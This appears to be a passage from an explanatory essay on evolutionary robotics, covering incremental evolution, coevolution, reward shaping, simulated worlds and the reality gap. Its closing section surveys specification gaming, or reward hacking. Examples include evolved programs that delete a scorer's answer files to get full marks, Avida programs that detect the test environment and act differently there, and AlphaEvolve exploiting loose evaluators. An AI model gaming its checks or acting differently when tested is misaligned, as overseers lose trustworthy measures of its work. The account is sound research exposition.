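In one successful population, the experimenters traced every ancestor of the most common final program. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in that line. Of the 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful changes reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two cut it by more than half, and one of those came immediately before EQU. It destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, and only two programs ever had the resulting genome. When the experimenters reversed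 this mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability. In two other populations, EQU also depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

A rule that kept only the best fifth of each generation, like the lamp robot's, would probably have deleted those two programs before they reproduced. In Avida, each newborn program replaces its parent or a neighbour at random, so a weak program can survive long enough to leave offspring. Graded rewards therefore worked together with a selection rule that didn't automatically remove weak programs.

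The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. Selection had preserved those 22 because the simpler functions were already rewarded. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a function that can be built from other useful ones, and replied that this is what evolutionary theory requires. That is a good answer for biologists, but engineers still have to find the useful parts. Logic functions make this unusually easy because their difficulty can be measured by counting nand operations, whereas memory and planning have no comparable measure.

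### Making the task harder in stages

In incremental evolution, agents evolve on a series of tasks or fitness measures that get harder, and each stage starts with the agents from the previous one. In *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior* (1997), Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen tried this on a predator that had to catch moving prey. The prey stood still at first, then moved faster and faster in later stages.

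By the end of a stage, the networks in a population have often become nearly identical, which leaves little variety for adapting to the next one. Gomez and Miikkulainen therefore kept the best network from each stage and evolved modifications to it. Each new genome was a list of numbers to add to that network's weights before the trial, so a modification of −0.2 changed a weight of 0.9 to 0.7. This restored variety to the population while keeping the search close to a network that already worked.

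Predators evolved in stages hunted more effectively and coped with a wider range of conditions than predators evolved directly on the full task. Direct evolution tends to find mechanical strategies, such as moving back and forth, which catch some prey but don't carry over to new situations.

In *Seeing the Light* (1994), Inman Harvey, Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff evolved a controller in stages, using a real camera hung from a movable frame. The controller first had to approach a large target, then a small one, and then a moving one. According to Duarte and colleagues, it evolved in few generations and performed well on the physical equipment. The large target helps the first generation because even a poorly aimed movement often ends near it.

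Duarte and colleagues used separate controllers for each part of the rescue task instead of training one network for the whole task. In the part where robots had to leave the room, those that failed scored between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the distance to the exit they had covered. Robots that got out scored between 5 and 6, with higher scores for faster exits. Even with this graded score, only three of ten runs produced a controller that found the exit in more than 90% of trials. In the other seven, the robots circled or spun, and sometimes reached the exit by accident.

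The experimenters then evolved networks to choose which of the finished controllers should drive the robot at each moment. These networks could be scored on picking a controller suited to the current part of the task, so the score didn't have to become more complicated as the task did. The combined controller completed more than 90% of rescues, both in simulation and on the real robot. Much of this success came from how the designers divided the rescue into parts.

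Lessin, Fussell and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method*, wrote a syllabus of skills for simulated creatures whose bodies evolved along with their controllers. One ten-step example begins with moving forward and turning left and right, continues with approaching a light and striking it, and ends with choosing between attack and retreat. After a creature had learned a skill, the program locked the parts of the controller responsible, so that later mutations couldn't damage them, and added a single switch that later skills could use to turn that skill on and off.

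This method roughly doubled the number of distinct behaviours in one creature, from a previous best of about five, set in 1994. The faster version of the method restricts changes to the body after the first skill, so a body that suits walking stays much the same even if it is badly shaped for striking. The slower version lets the body keep changing but has to retest the old skills each time.

### When stages don't help

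Without locking, a population can lose an early skill while it practises a later one. *Simultaneous incremental neuroevolution of motor control, navigation and object manipulation* (Stanton, 2017) measured this with a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a target on the far side of a wall. The wall could be up to 10 centimetres high, and every robot in a generation faced the same height. Stanton compared sixteen schedules for changing the height, with 100 runs of 5,000 generations for each. After each run, he tested the population on walls from zero to full height, in steps of 1%. The table gives seven of the schedules.

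| Height of the wall during evolution | Runs that succeeded at 95% of heights | Runs that succeeded at every height |
|---|---|---|
| Full height throughout | 0% | 0% |
| Rising steadily | 1% | 0% |
| Rising while average fitness held up, falling when it dropped | 2% | 0% |
| Random | 13% | 5% |
| Up and down every 50 generations | 21% | 11% |
| Up and down, with a steadily growing range | 39% | 16% |
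| Up and down, with a range that grew while fitness held up | 48% | 20% |

The steadily rising wall did almost as badly as the full-height wall because the populations lost skills they had evolved earlier. Over the course of the runs, populations facing the rising wall succeeded at more heights than those facing a wall that simply went up and down. By the end, however, only 10% of the rising-wall populations contained a robot that could reach the target with no wall in the way, compared with at least 69% under the schedules with a growing range of heights. Those schedules regularly returned to low walls, so selection kept favoring the old skill.

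The best interval between returns was about 50 to 100 generations. With much shorter intervals, the schedule worked like random heights, and with much longer ones, it worked like a steady rise. Random heights produced more runs that were highly successful than the steady rise did, but their median result was lower, so they were riskier. Stanton advises designers to try several intervals, because the best one probably depends on the task. Designers can easily detect forgetting, which the current score doesn't show, by retesting the current population on the earlier stages.

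Whether an early stage helps can depend on the task chosen for it. In *Application of an Incremental Evolution Technique to Spacecraft Design Optimization*, Fukunaga evolved the length and diameter of a probe that had to bury itself in Martian soil on impact. The population spent 30 generations on soil of one hardness and then 70 on the target soil. Over 30 runs for each hardness, starting with the softest soil gave better designs than using the target soil throughout, while starting with the hardest gave worse ones.

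Each design had only two numbers to choose, so Fukunaga could plot the fitness landscapes. In soft soil, every design that could physically be built also penetrated the ground. In harder soils, some designs scattered among the good ones bounced off and scored zero. The best designs were in roughly the same place in every soil. He concluded that an early stage should have an easier landscape to search than the final one, with its best solutions in the same region. A task that seems easier to a person may not meet one or both of these conditions.

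The second condition may explain a case in which stages brought no benefit. In *Incremental Evolution of Robot Controllers for a Highly Integrated Task*, Christensen and Dorigo evolved controllers for physically connected robots that had to move together toward a light without falling into holes. They tried teaching parts of the behaviour in sequence, and also tried making the arena more complex in stages. Duarte and colleagues report that neither method did better than evolving on the full task from the start.

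In this task, every movement has to bring the group of robots nearer the light and keep it out of the holes. If an early score rewards the robots for driving straight at a light, they learn a habit that evolution has to undo once holes appear. Such a score is deceptive because improving it leads the search away from the desired behaviour.

To find out whether stages are helping, a designer needs a control group that spends the same total number of trials on the final task alone. Fukunaga's comparison did this, because the 30 early generations counted toward each run's total of 100. Comparing only the generations after the last change would leave out the trials spent on earlier stages. If a staged population takes as long to master the final task as a new random population, the early stages have taught it nothing useful. If it takes longer, they have probably left it with a bad habit. The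 designer also needs several runs of each kind, since only a minority succeeded even under Stanton's best schedule.

### Letting opponents set the difficulty

In competitive coevolution, an agent's fitness depends on contests with other agents that are also evolving. Early opponents are as incompetent as the agents themselves, so some agents can win by chance. Opponents improve as the agents do, so the task gets harder without anyone having to plan the stages.

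In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004) evolved controllers for a duel between two simulated robots. The robots start on opposite sides of a room, facing away from each other. They use energy by moving and regain it by eating food. When they collide, the one with more energy wins. Each robot can sense food, walls and its opponent, and can tell which robot has more energy.

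Two populations evolved side by side. In each generation, a robot played 24 games, two against each of 12 opponents from the other population, and scored a point for each win. A game without a winner after 750 time steps scored nothing. Four of the opponents were current champions with different kinds of network. The other eight were random picks from a "hall of fame" of past generations' champions.

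The networks began with no neurons between sensors and motors, and mutations could add neurons and connections. In one run, the best robot at generation 100 followed its opponent even when it had less energy and would lose a collision. By generation 200, robots of the same species had learned to rest when low on energy while the opponent wasted its own by running around. By generation 267, a new neuron let them switch suddenly to an all-out attack. By generation 315, they kept their distance, rested and gathered food, and attacked only when they were sure to win. Robots were scored only on wins, with no separate reward for resting or timing.

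Coevolution can also cycle, meaning that both populations keep changing without getting better overall. Suppose a robot learns to dodge left, and its opponents respond by attacking on that side. If the robot then learns to dodge right and loses the ability to dodge left, its opponents can switch to attacking on the right, and dodging left works again. A hall of fame of past opponents discourages cycling because a robot loses points when it can no longer beat an old opponent.

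Win rates can't reveal cycling, since each population is measured only against the other. Stanley and Miikkulainen therefore kept a list of dominant strategies. A new champion joined the list only if it beat every strategy already on it, playing 288 games against each. Thirteen runs of 500 generations produced lists averaging 15 strategies, so the robots did improve.

The hall of fame wasn't enough by itself to sustain this progress. With the same method of choosing opponents but large networks of fixed size, the final robots could beat strategies only about 40% of the way up those lists on average, compared with 91% for robots from the runs with growing networks. The fixed networks took 500 generations to reach the level the growing ones reached after about 24. New neurons allowed a robot to add a skill without overwriting an old one, much as locking did for Lessin's creatures.

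Coevolution can also stop rewarding partial progress. If one population gets so far ahead that every member of the other loses all 24 games, the losers all score 0 and the winners all score 24. The scores then no longer separate better individuals from worse ones in either population, and the bootstrap problem returns mid-run. A hall of fame reduces this risk too, because the losing side still plays some weak early champions.

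Stanley and Miikkulainen describe the duel as having no explicit fitness function, but they decided what counted as winning and arranged the food, the energy used by moving and the energy sensor so that foraging and retreating could help a competitor win. Their experiment is good evidence that a designer can specify victory without specifying the steps toward it. But a contest rewards only what helps win it, so winning doesn't show that the champions could do anything else.

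### Learning within a lifetime

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, 1987) showed how learning can create a gradient where the task has none. It describes a network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) arrangements is useful, and an arrangement with 19 connections right is no better than one with none right.

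Each gene in their model is 1 for a connection that is present, 0 for one that is absent, or ? for one left to learning. In the first generation, a gene has a 25% chance of being 1, a 25% chance of being 0, and a 50% chance of being ?. Each agent then makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided connections, and stops if it finds the right arrangement. If it has n guesses left at that point, its fitness is

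1 + 19n/1000

An agent that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one that succeeds immediately has a fitness of nearly 20. Offspring inherit the genes, including the question marks, but not what their parents learned.

A genome with ten correct genes and ten question marks leaves 1,024 ways to fill in the question marks, and the agent's average fitness is about 8. If a mutation replaces a question mark with the correct gene, the number of possibilities halves and average fitness rises to about 12. A second such mutation raises it to about 15. Selection can therefore favour each step toward the right arrangement, although partial success at the task earns no credit. A genome with even one wrong gene always scores 1, because learning can't change that gene.

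Hinton and Nowlan used a population of 1,000. Without question marks, a random population of that size would contain the right arrangement about once in 1,000 generations. With them, about one random agent in 1,800 can learn it, so the first success should come within about two generations. In their simulation, wrong genes soon became rare and correct ones spread, but many question marks remained. By then they barely lowered fitness, since an agent with five question marks averages 19.4, and replacing one with the correct gene adds only about 0.3. Biologists call this influence of learning on inherited traits the Baldwin effect.

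The saving looks smaller when measured in guesses. A thousand agents with 1,000 guesses each can make a million guesses in one generation, about as many as there are arrangements. Blind search would need about as many attempts to find the answer. The model therefore shows an advantage only if a guess during an agent's life takes much less time or computation than building and testing a new agent. That is plausible for animals, which can try many actions in a day but take months or years to reproduce. It may not hold for a simulated robot, because each guess may need its own trial.

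The agents must also recognise the right arrangement when they find it. A robot that learns needs an internal signal of success, and the designer must supply one if none has evolved.

### Progress bonuses that can't be farmed

A learning agent can also face a bootstrap problem if its only reward comes at the end of the task. The obvious remedy is a bonus for progress, but an agent can collect a careless bonus without finishing the task. Suppose the lamp robot earns one point for every metre it moves closer to the lamp and loses nothing for moving away. It can drive from two metres away to one metre away, go back, and repeat. If each lap takes five seconds, it earns six points in a thirty-second trial, compared with two for driving straight to the lamp.

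Subtracting a point for every metre lost would remove the profit from each lap. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their bonus for moving from a state s to the next state s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is any number the designer assigns to each state, such as minus the distance to the lamp. Reinforcement learning multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step the reward is delayed.

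Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The terms in between cancel because the agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving. In a very long task, γᵀ shrinks toward zero when γ is below 1. In a task that ends, the designer can set the final state's potential to zero. In both cases only −Φ(first state) remains, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the best behaviour without the bonus is still the best with it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus not of this form will change the best behaviour in at least some tasks.

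A reinforcement learner can use each bonus as it arrives, but evolution uses only the trial's total. If the potential of the final state is zero and every agent starts from the same place, all agents receive the same total bonus. The bonuses then don't help selection distinguish between agents, so the bootstrap problem remains unless the agents use the bonuses to learn during the trial.

The designer could leave the final potential in the sum instead. With γ = 1, a potential of −d/2 and a start two metres from the lamp, the total bonus is 1 − d/2, which is the lamp robot's original fitness function. Driving in laps still earns nothing extra, but the guarantee about the best behaviour no longer holds. Suppose touching the lamp is the real goal and earns 1 point, and the potential is −d. A robot that parks ten centimetres short of the lamp then scores 1.9, more than the 1 point scored by a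 robot that touches the lamp and returns to its starting point.

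## What must the simulated world contain?

A fitness function can compare only what agents do, and much of what they can do depends on the world. Suppose a mutation lets the lamp robot remember which side the light was last on. If the lamp is always in view, the memory changes nothing, because the sensors already show which way to turn. If a pillar hides the lamp for part of the trip, a robot that remembers can keep turning the right way and will score higher under the same formula, 1 − d/2. If memory also drains a battery, the robot may stop short of the lamp, and the mutation will die out. A behaviour evolves only where the world makes it possible and useful enough to outweigh its drawbacks, and the formula includes none of these conditions.

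*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the worlds used in reinforcement learning, separates the environment from the task. The environment consists of the possible states, the available actions and the rule that gives the probability of each next state. The task adds the reward, the starting states, the discount factor and the condition that ends a trial. The same maze can therefore be used for different tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. The division is useful, but the starting states, which it assigns to the task, can make an ability worthless as easily as a wall in the maze can.

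### Remembering with the body

A T-shaped maze looks like a simple test of memory. The robot drives up a corridor, passes a light on the left or right wall, and reaches a junction where it must turn toward the side the light was on. By then the light is out of view. The light is on the left in half of the trials, so a robot that always turns left succeeds 50% of the time.

A controller without memory can still succeed every time if it has two reflexes, one that steers toward light and one that keeps the robot close to the nearer wall. A light on the left draws the robot to the left wall. The robot follows that wall up the corridor, so its position shows which side the light was on, and when the wall bends left at the junction, the robot turns left too. Luo and colleagues point out that an agent needs a record of the past only when its current observation is incomplete. Here the wall sensors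 give different readings in the two cases, so the current observation is enough.

To prevent this, the designer can narrow the corridor after the light until the robot barely fits, and put a gate at the end that holds it still for a second. The robot then reaches the junction in the same place, facing the same way and at rest, whichever light it passed. A memoryless controller gets the same readings in both cases and must respond in the same way, so it can't average more than 50%. A network with feedback connections can still score 100% by keeping some trace of the light in its activity.

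The change also removes an easy first step, because every controller without memory now scores about 50%. This could bring back the bootstrap problem. The designer could start with a very short narrow section, where a neuron whose activity fades slowly would provide enough memory, and lengthen the section later.

A simple way to check for reflex solutions the designer hasn't thought of is to evolve controllers without memory in the same maze, then retest the best of them on fresh trials. The retest is needed because the luckiest of many guessers will score above 50%. If any controller still does clearly better than chance, something in the maze reveals the answer.

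### When intelligence doesn't pay

Even an ability that helps an agent can lose to a cheaper one. Suppose the lamp robot's sensors are sometimes wired the wrong way round, so that a bright left sensor means the lamp is on the right. One robot inherits a fixed steering rule, which is correct in a fraction p of trials. Another spends the first t seconds of a T-second trial finding out how its sensors are wired, and loses a fraction c of its score because its larger brain uses energy. If a robot earns points at a steady rate while it steers correctly and nothing otherwise, the learner does better on average only when

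(1 − c) × (1 − t/T) > p

A learner that needs ten seconds to learn in a thirty-second trial earns 67% of the maximum if there is no penalty for having a brain. That beats a fixed rule that is right half the time, but not one that is right three-quarters of the time. A 20% brain penalty cuts the learner's earnings to 53%, barely more than the first rule earns. In a twelve-second trial, it would earn only 17%, even without the penalty. If the wiring never changes, a fixed rule can be right every time (p = 1), and no learner can beat it.

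Short lives and the high energy use of brains weakened natural selection for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom add that when selection for one improvement is weak, the improvement spreads slowly, which delays any later improvement that depends on it.

A stable environment can also select against learning. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, explain that if a challenge stays the same for many generations and time spent learning lowers fitness, evolution may favour genetic changes that shorten the learning. Hinton and Nowlan's model showed this process, called the Baldwin effect, on a problem whose correct answer never changed.

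A designer who wants agents to keep learning must therefore keep changing something at the right speed. In the example, the wiring should change between trials but stay fixed within each one, because ten seconds of learning would be useless if the wiring changed every two seconds.

### An artificial world or a copy of nature?

In software, the designer sets these costs and lifespans. Shulman and Bostrom would make the world itself artificial too, partly to save computation and partly because our ancestors' surroundings also favoured fast instinctive reactions and finely tuned vision, which a world built around problem-solving need not reward. AI programs already worked in very abstract worlds, such as theorem proving and tournaments of simple games. Simulating physics accurately down to the smallest particles would make the computation hopeless, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best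 environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature.

The argument was plausible but unproven, since nobody had evolved a general reasoner in an abstract world. The designer would also have to know which problems lead toward general reasoning.

The opposing view, embodied cognition, holds that intelligence depends on a body acting in a physical world. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that design bodies and controllers together, cites Pfeifer and Scheier's claim that the body is an essential part of cognitive processing. The standard example is the passive dynamic walker, a machine that walks stably without software because of how it is built. An abstract world would leave out the physics that makes such solutions possible. In a physical world, friction, momentum and obstacles also combine to create problems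 for agents that the designer didn't have to write.

The walker is good evidence about walking, but it doesn't show that an agent needs a body to prove theorems. Wang and colleagues concede that passive solutions of this kind support few behaviours and work only under restricted conditions. Recent practice seems to favour Shulman and Bostrom's view. Luo and colleagues describe many newer environments that replace physics with text, web pages or software tools. But the agents in these environments usually start from language models trained on text written by people with bodies, so their success doesn't show that evolution could start from scratch in such a world. Robots do need simulated physics, because the behaviour wanted from them is physical.

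### Sims's virtual creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims, at the computer maker Thinking Machines, evolved the bodies of virtual creatures together with their brains. He showed that very short scoring rules could produce a wide variety of creatures in a simulated physical world.

Each genome was a graph, a set of nodes joined by connections. A node described one solid block, including its size and the type of joint that attached it to its parent. A connection described where the next block went, at what angle and scale, and whether to mirror it. Two connections from a body to the same leg node produced two legs, and a node connected to itself produced a chain of similar segments. One mutation to the leg node could therefore reshape every leg. Each node also contained a small circuit of neurons, which the program copied along with the block, so each new body part had its own controller. The neurons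 could compute 23 functions, including sums, memory and oscillating waves.

Creatures could sense the angles of their joints, contact with surfaces and the direction of a light. Each muscle's maximum strength was proportional to the cross-section of the blocks it joined. Mass grows with volume, so a scaled-up creature was weaker for its weight, as large animals are.

Sims made a different world and score for each task:

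| Task | World | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming | No gravity, with drag on moving surfaces | Speed, with the end of the trial counting more |
| Walking | Gravity and a floor with friction | Horizontal speed |
| Jumping | Gravity and a floor | Greatest height of the lowest part |
| Following | Water or land | Average speed toward a light over several positions |

A typical population had 300 creatures, of which the best fifth survived each generation, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations. The swimmers included paddlers, tail-waggers and long water snakes. On land, creatures shuffled, hopped or pulled themselves along like inchworms. Several of the light-followers grew steering fins. Within one run the population usually settled on a single type, but separate runs scored the same way produced quite different types. After Sims moved a water snake onto land, its descendants evolved to crawl.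 In Sims (1994), *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, creatures evolved through contests instead of fixed measures of movement.

The physics had to be reasonably accurate, because evolution would exploit any error that gave a creature energy from nowhere, even a rounding error. For example, a simulator may push overlapping blocks apart with a spring force, so a creature that starts with deeply overlapping blocks can gain a burst of speed without using its muscles. Sims's program discarded creatures whose parts stayed overlapped, and it shortened the time step whenever a collision would have let blocks sink too far into each other. Before a walking trial, the program turned off each creature's muscles and let it collapse until it stopped falling, because a tall creature could otherwise gain speed by toppling over.

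One way to find the remaining errors in the simulator was to watch for impossible movements, which Sims called lazy and often amusing, though not necessarily practical. The page for his video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* mentions outtakes of unexpected cheating. A more systematic check is to compare the energy a creature gains with the work done by its muscles and gravity, since any surplus comes from simulator errors.

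### Does harder ground produce better bodies?

Sims changed the simulated world to get a different behaviour. Gupta and colleagues tested whether a harder world would produce bodies better at learning in general. Their agents had a spherical head and up to ten limbs, which allowed about 10¹⁸ different bodies. Only the body evolved, and each new agent learned to control its body from scratch with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

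The experimenters used three worlds. One was flat, and another had hills, steps and rubble that were rearranged at random for every trial. In the third and hardest, the agent had to push a box across such terrain to a target. Each run started with 576 random bodies. Each body learned for 5 million time steps, and its fitness was its average reward over roughly the last 100,000. The program then repeatedly drew four bodies, copied the fittest with a mutation, trained the copy and removed the oldest body in the population. Removing the oldest instead of the worst gave weak bodies time to leave improved descendants, much as in Avida. A run trained about 4,000 bodies, and the experimenters did three runs in each world.

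They then took the ten best bodies from each world and trained new controllers for them on eight new tasks, such as patrolling, climbing a slope and moving a ball, with five repeats per body. Bodies from the box-pushing world outperformed those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from rough ground without a box did better than the flat-ground bodies on five of the six tasks that tested agility and stability, but about the same on the two that involved moving objects. When the experimenters cut the learning time to a fifth, both groups' advantage over the flat-ground bodies grew.

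Some of the box-pushers' advantage probably came from practice at similar tasks, since many had evolved claw-like arms and two of the new tasks involved moving objects. That can't explain their lead in the other tasks. The comparison between rough and flat ground is cleaner because only the terrain differed.

Learning also got faster as the bodies evolved. Within about ten generations, the average time to reach a fixed standard fell by half, although the score counted only performance at the end of learning. Gupta and colleagues suggest that stable, energy-efficient bodies are easier to control, which helps early and late in learning. They describe this as intelligence in the body. But the learning algorithm was the same in every world, so the experiment doesn't show that rough ground produces a better brain.

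Other experiments weaken the claim that complex worlds produce complex agents. *On the relationship between environmental and morphological complexity in evolved robots* reported that they do, but a larger study, Auerbach and Bongard's *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines* (2014), qualified that finding. Auerbach and Bongard evolved bodies to travel over flat ground or over rows of slippery blocks, where they could get a grip only in the gaps. They combined seven block heights with seven gap widths, each ranging from 2.5 centimetres to 1.6 metres, to make 49 icy worlds. They did 100 runs in each world and the same number on flat ground for comparison. They measured a body's complexity by how varied and unpredictable its surface angles were.

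The icy worlds didn't consistently produce more complex bodies than flat ground did. Choosing parents at random produced the most complex bodies, partly because their genomes had gone through more rounds of mutation. When the experimenters allowed for this, selection for movement increased complexity beyond what chance would produce, both in the icy worlds and on flat ground.

The worlds produced different results only in a second set of runs, in which the experimenters selected for simple bodies as well as for distance travelled, as two separate objectives. Many icy worlds produced significantly more complex bodies than flat ground. But making a world harder helps only while some agents can still make progress in it. The worlds with tall blocks and wide gaps produced simpler bodies than flat ground, because creatures got stuck whatever their shape. Distance no longer separated good bodies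 from bad ones, so most of the selection was for simplicity.

The result also depends on what counts as complexity. In *On the Relationship Between Environmental and Mechanical Complexity in Evolved Robots*, Auerbach and Bongard used a measure based on a robot's mechanical degrees of freedom, roughly the independent ways its parts can move, and found that complexity fell in the more complex worlds. A critic quoted in *Criticality-Driven Evolution of Adaptable Morphologies of Voxel-Based Soft-Robots* adds that a complexity score is of little use for identifying simple traits such as the number of limbs. Neither a difficult world nor an elaborate body guarantees a particular ability, so a designer who wants one has to test for it directly.

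### Crossing the reality gap

Evolution can exploit a simulator's inaccuracies even when the simulator breaks no law of physics. A controller may depend on the exact brightness of a lamp or grip of a floor in simulation, then fail on a real robot where these are slightly different, a loss of performance called the reality gap.

Making the simulation more accurate helps, but some error always remains. Nick Jakobi, who worked on evolutionary robotics at Sussex in the 1990s, proposed a simpler remedy, minimal simulation. The designer lists the few features of the world that the behaviour has to use and models them accurately, with small random variations to cover measurement errors. Everything else in the simulation varies randomly from trial to trial. A controller that relies on one of these random features will succeed in some trials and fail in others, which lowers its average score.

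With the lamp robot's original genome, the left wheel's speed minus the right wheel's is 0.8 × (R − L), so the robot turns toward the brighter side. Suppose a mutation raises the left wheel's constant by 0.1, making the difference 0.8 × (R − L) + 0.1. When the lamp is to the left and L is 0.2 higher than R, the difference is −0.06 and the robot still turns left. With a lamp half as bright, L is only 0.1 higher, the difference is +0.02, and the robot turns away from the lamp. In a simulation with one fixed brightness, the mutant might score as well as the original. If the brightness changes between trials, the mutant will often fail, and selection will favour controllers whose two constants are equal.

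The designer has to choose the random features carefully. If the simulation also randomised which sensor was nearer the lamp, no controller could evolve to steer by the readings. Randomising features can't remove an error that is present in every trial, so a simulator that leaks energy still needs repair. Random conditions also add noise to the scores, so each controller needs more trials.

The same method can prevent agents from solving a task by reflex. In the T-maze, the designer could randomly change the robot's position and heading after it passes the light, instead of building a narrow corridor.

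### What realism costs

Every added detail competes with the search for the same computing time. The size of a search is

population × generations × trials per agent × steps per trial

If the lamp robot evolves for 100 generations of 100 robots, and each robot gets ten 30-second trials at 20 steps a second, the search would need 100 × 100 × 10 × 600, or 60 million, steps. At 1,000 steps a second, a speed that the ARC-AGI-3 games of 2026 reach, this would take about 17 hours on one processor.

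If more realistic physics made each step ten times slower, the search would take a week. To stay within 17 hours, the designer would have to cut the population to ten robots, stop after ten generations or give each robot a single trial, which would make its score depend more on luck. Randomised conditions can also lengthen the search. With 64 trials per robot, the number Keymeulen and colleagues used, it would take four and a half days even at the original speed.

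Sims's computing budget was small by this measure. A run with 300 creatures, 100 generations and ten-second trials comes to at most 83 hours of simulated time. It took around three hours on a computer with 32 processors, or about 96 processor-hours, so each processor simulated its creature in close to real time. Auerbach and Bongard's experiments used over 100 processor-years because they had detailed bodies and many runs. Divided among the 19,600 main runs, that is about 45 processor-hours each.

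Learning within a lifetime further multiplies the computation needed. Wang and colleagues note that even a small change to a body can make its old controller useless, so testing a new body usually means training a controller from scratch. Faster hardware offsets some of the added computing time. *DARLEI* (2023), for example, moved the body designs of Gupta and colleagues to a simulator that runs on graphics processors.

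The original study simulated 4,000 bodies for 5 million steps each, or 20 billion steps in total. The run took under 16 hours on 1,152 processors, at about 350,000 steps a second, or 300 per processor, including the time spent on learning. If each step had taken ten times as long, the same 16 hours would have covered only 400 bodies. The starting population alone had 576, so selection would not have begun.

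## What if agents score well without doing what was meant?

An evolutionary algorithm selects genomes by their score, so if a mutation raises the score in a way the designer never thought of, the algorithm copies that genome like any other high scorer. The result is specification gaming, in which agents score well on the stated measure without doing what its designer meant. Researchers who train language models usually call this reward hacking.

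An exploit that appears once can spread through a whole population in a few generations. Suppose one lamp robot in 100 exploits a simulator fault and scores slightly higher than all the others. The best 20 robots survive and leave four offspring each on average, so five robots have the exploit in the next generation and 25 in the one after. Robots with the exploit then take all 20 surviving places, and those that steered properly die out. By the third generation every robot has the exploit, unless mutation breaks it.

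In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts of evolved agents and programs that surprised the researchers who ran them. They think the most common surprise is probably that the score selected for something other than what the researcher intended. They picked the stories from 90 replies to a call for anecdotes, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

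The fault can lie in the score itself, in the simulated world, or in the program that does the scoring.

### A score that leaves something out

Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Others produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, and some creatures then did nearly ten times better. These had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first, and swung the foot of the pole high into the air. Both heights increase in a jump, but neither score required the whole body to leave the ground. Scoring the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment would rule out these creatures, since their heads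 were near the ground when their feet were up.

A lens system evolved by Christian Gagné and colleagues performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier search by another method. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer tried to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, scoring evolved layouts by a standard geological measure of fit. The layouts scored very well, but an expert dismissed them, saying nobody with experience of seismic data could accept them. Experts hadn't ruled out such answers beforehand because it hadn't occurred to them that anyone would propose one.

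### A fault in the simulated world

Karl Sims had to remove several errors in his physics simulation that gave creatures free energy, and later simulators also had errors. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate across the floor. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator set its time step.

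In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that penalised stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspect the simulator. The controllers were producing a force too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

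Repairing such a fault may only expose the next one. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested energy model as the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

### A fault in the scoring program

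GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and scores each changed program by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, the tests for a sorting program checked whether its output was in order, but not whether it contained the original items. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the scoring program compared each output with correct answers kept in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave full marks to it and to the rest of the population. The researchers changed the fitness function or banned certain operations, and eventually got real repairs.

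Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs in Avida, a world of self-copying programs, withstand mutation, while preventing them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs.

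Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. If such a program performs a task with probability p, it passes the test with probability 1 − p and benefits afterwards with probability p. The chance of both, p × (1 − p), is greatest when p is one half. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment, and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

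### Current systems

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary system in which a language model writes the mutations and an automatic evaluator scores the resulting programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon". Some evaluators, for example, had to check a condition such as positivity everywhere but tested only an approximation, and the search exploited the difference. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve had to find a quantity showing that each step of a geometric procedure makes progress. Early runs exploited a count of objects created so far, which changes as the procedure runs whether or not the problem gets simpler.

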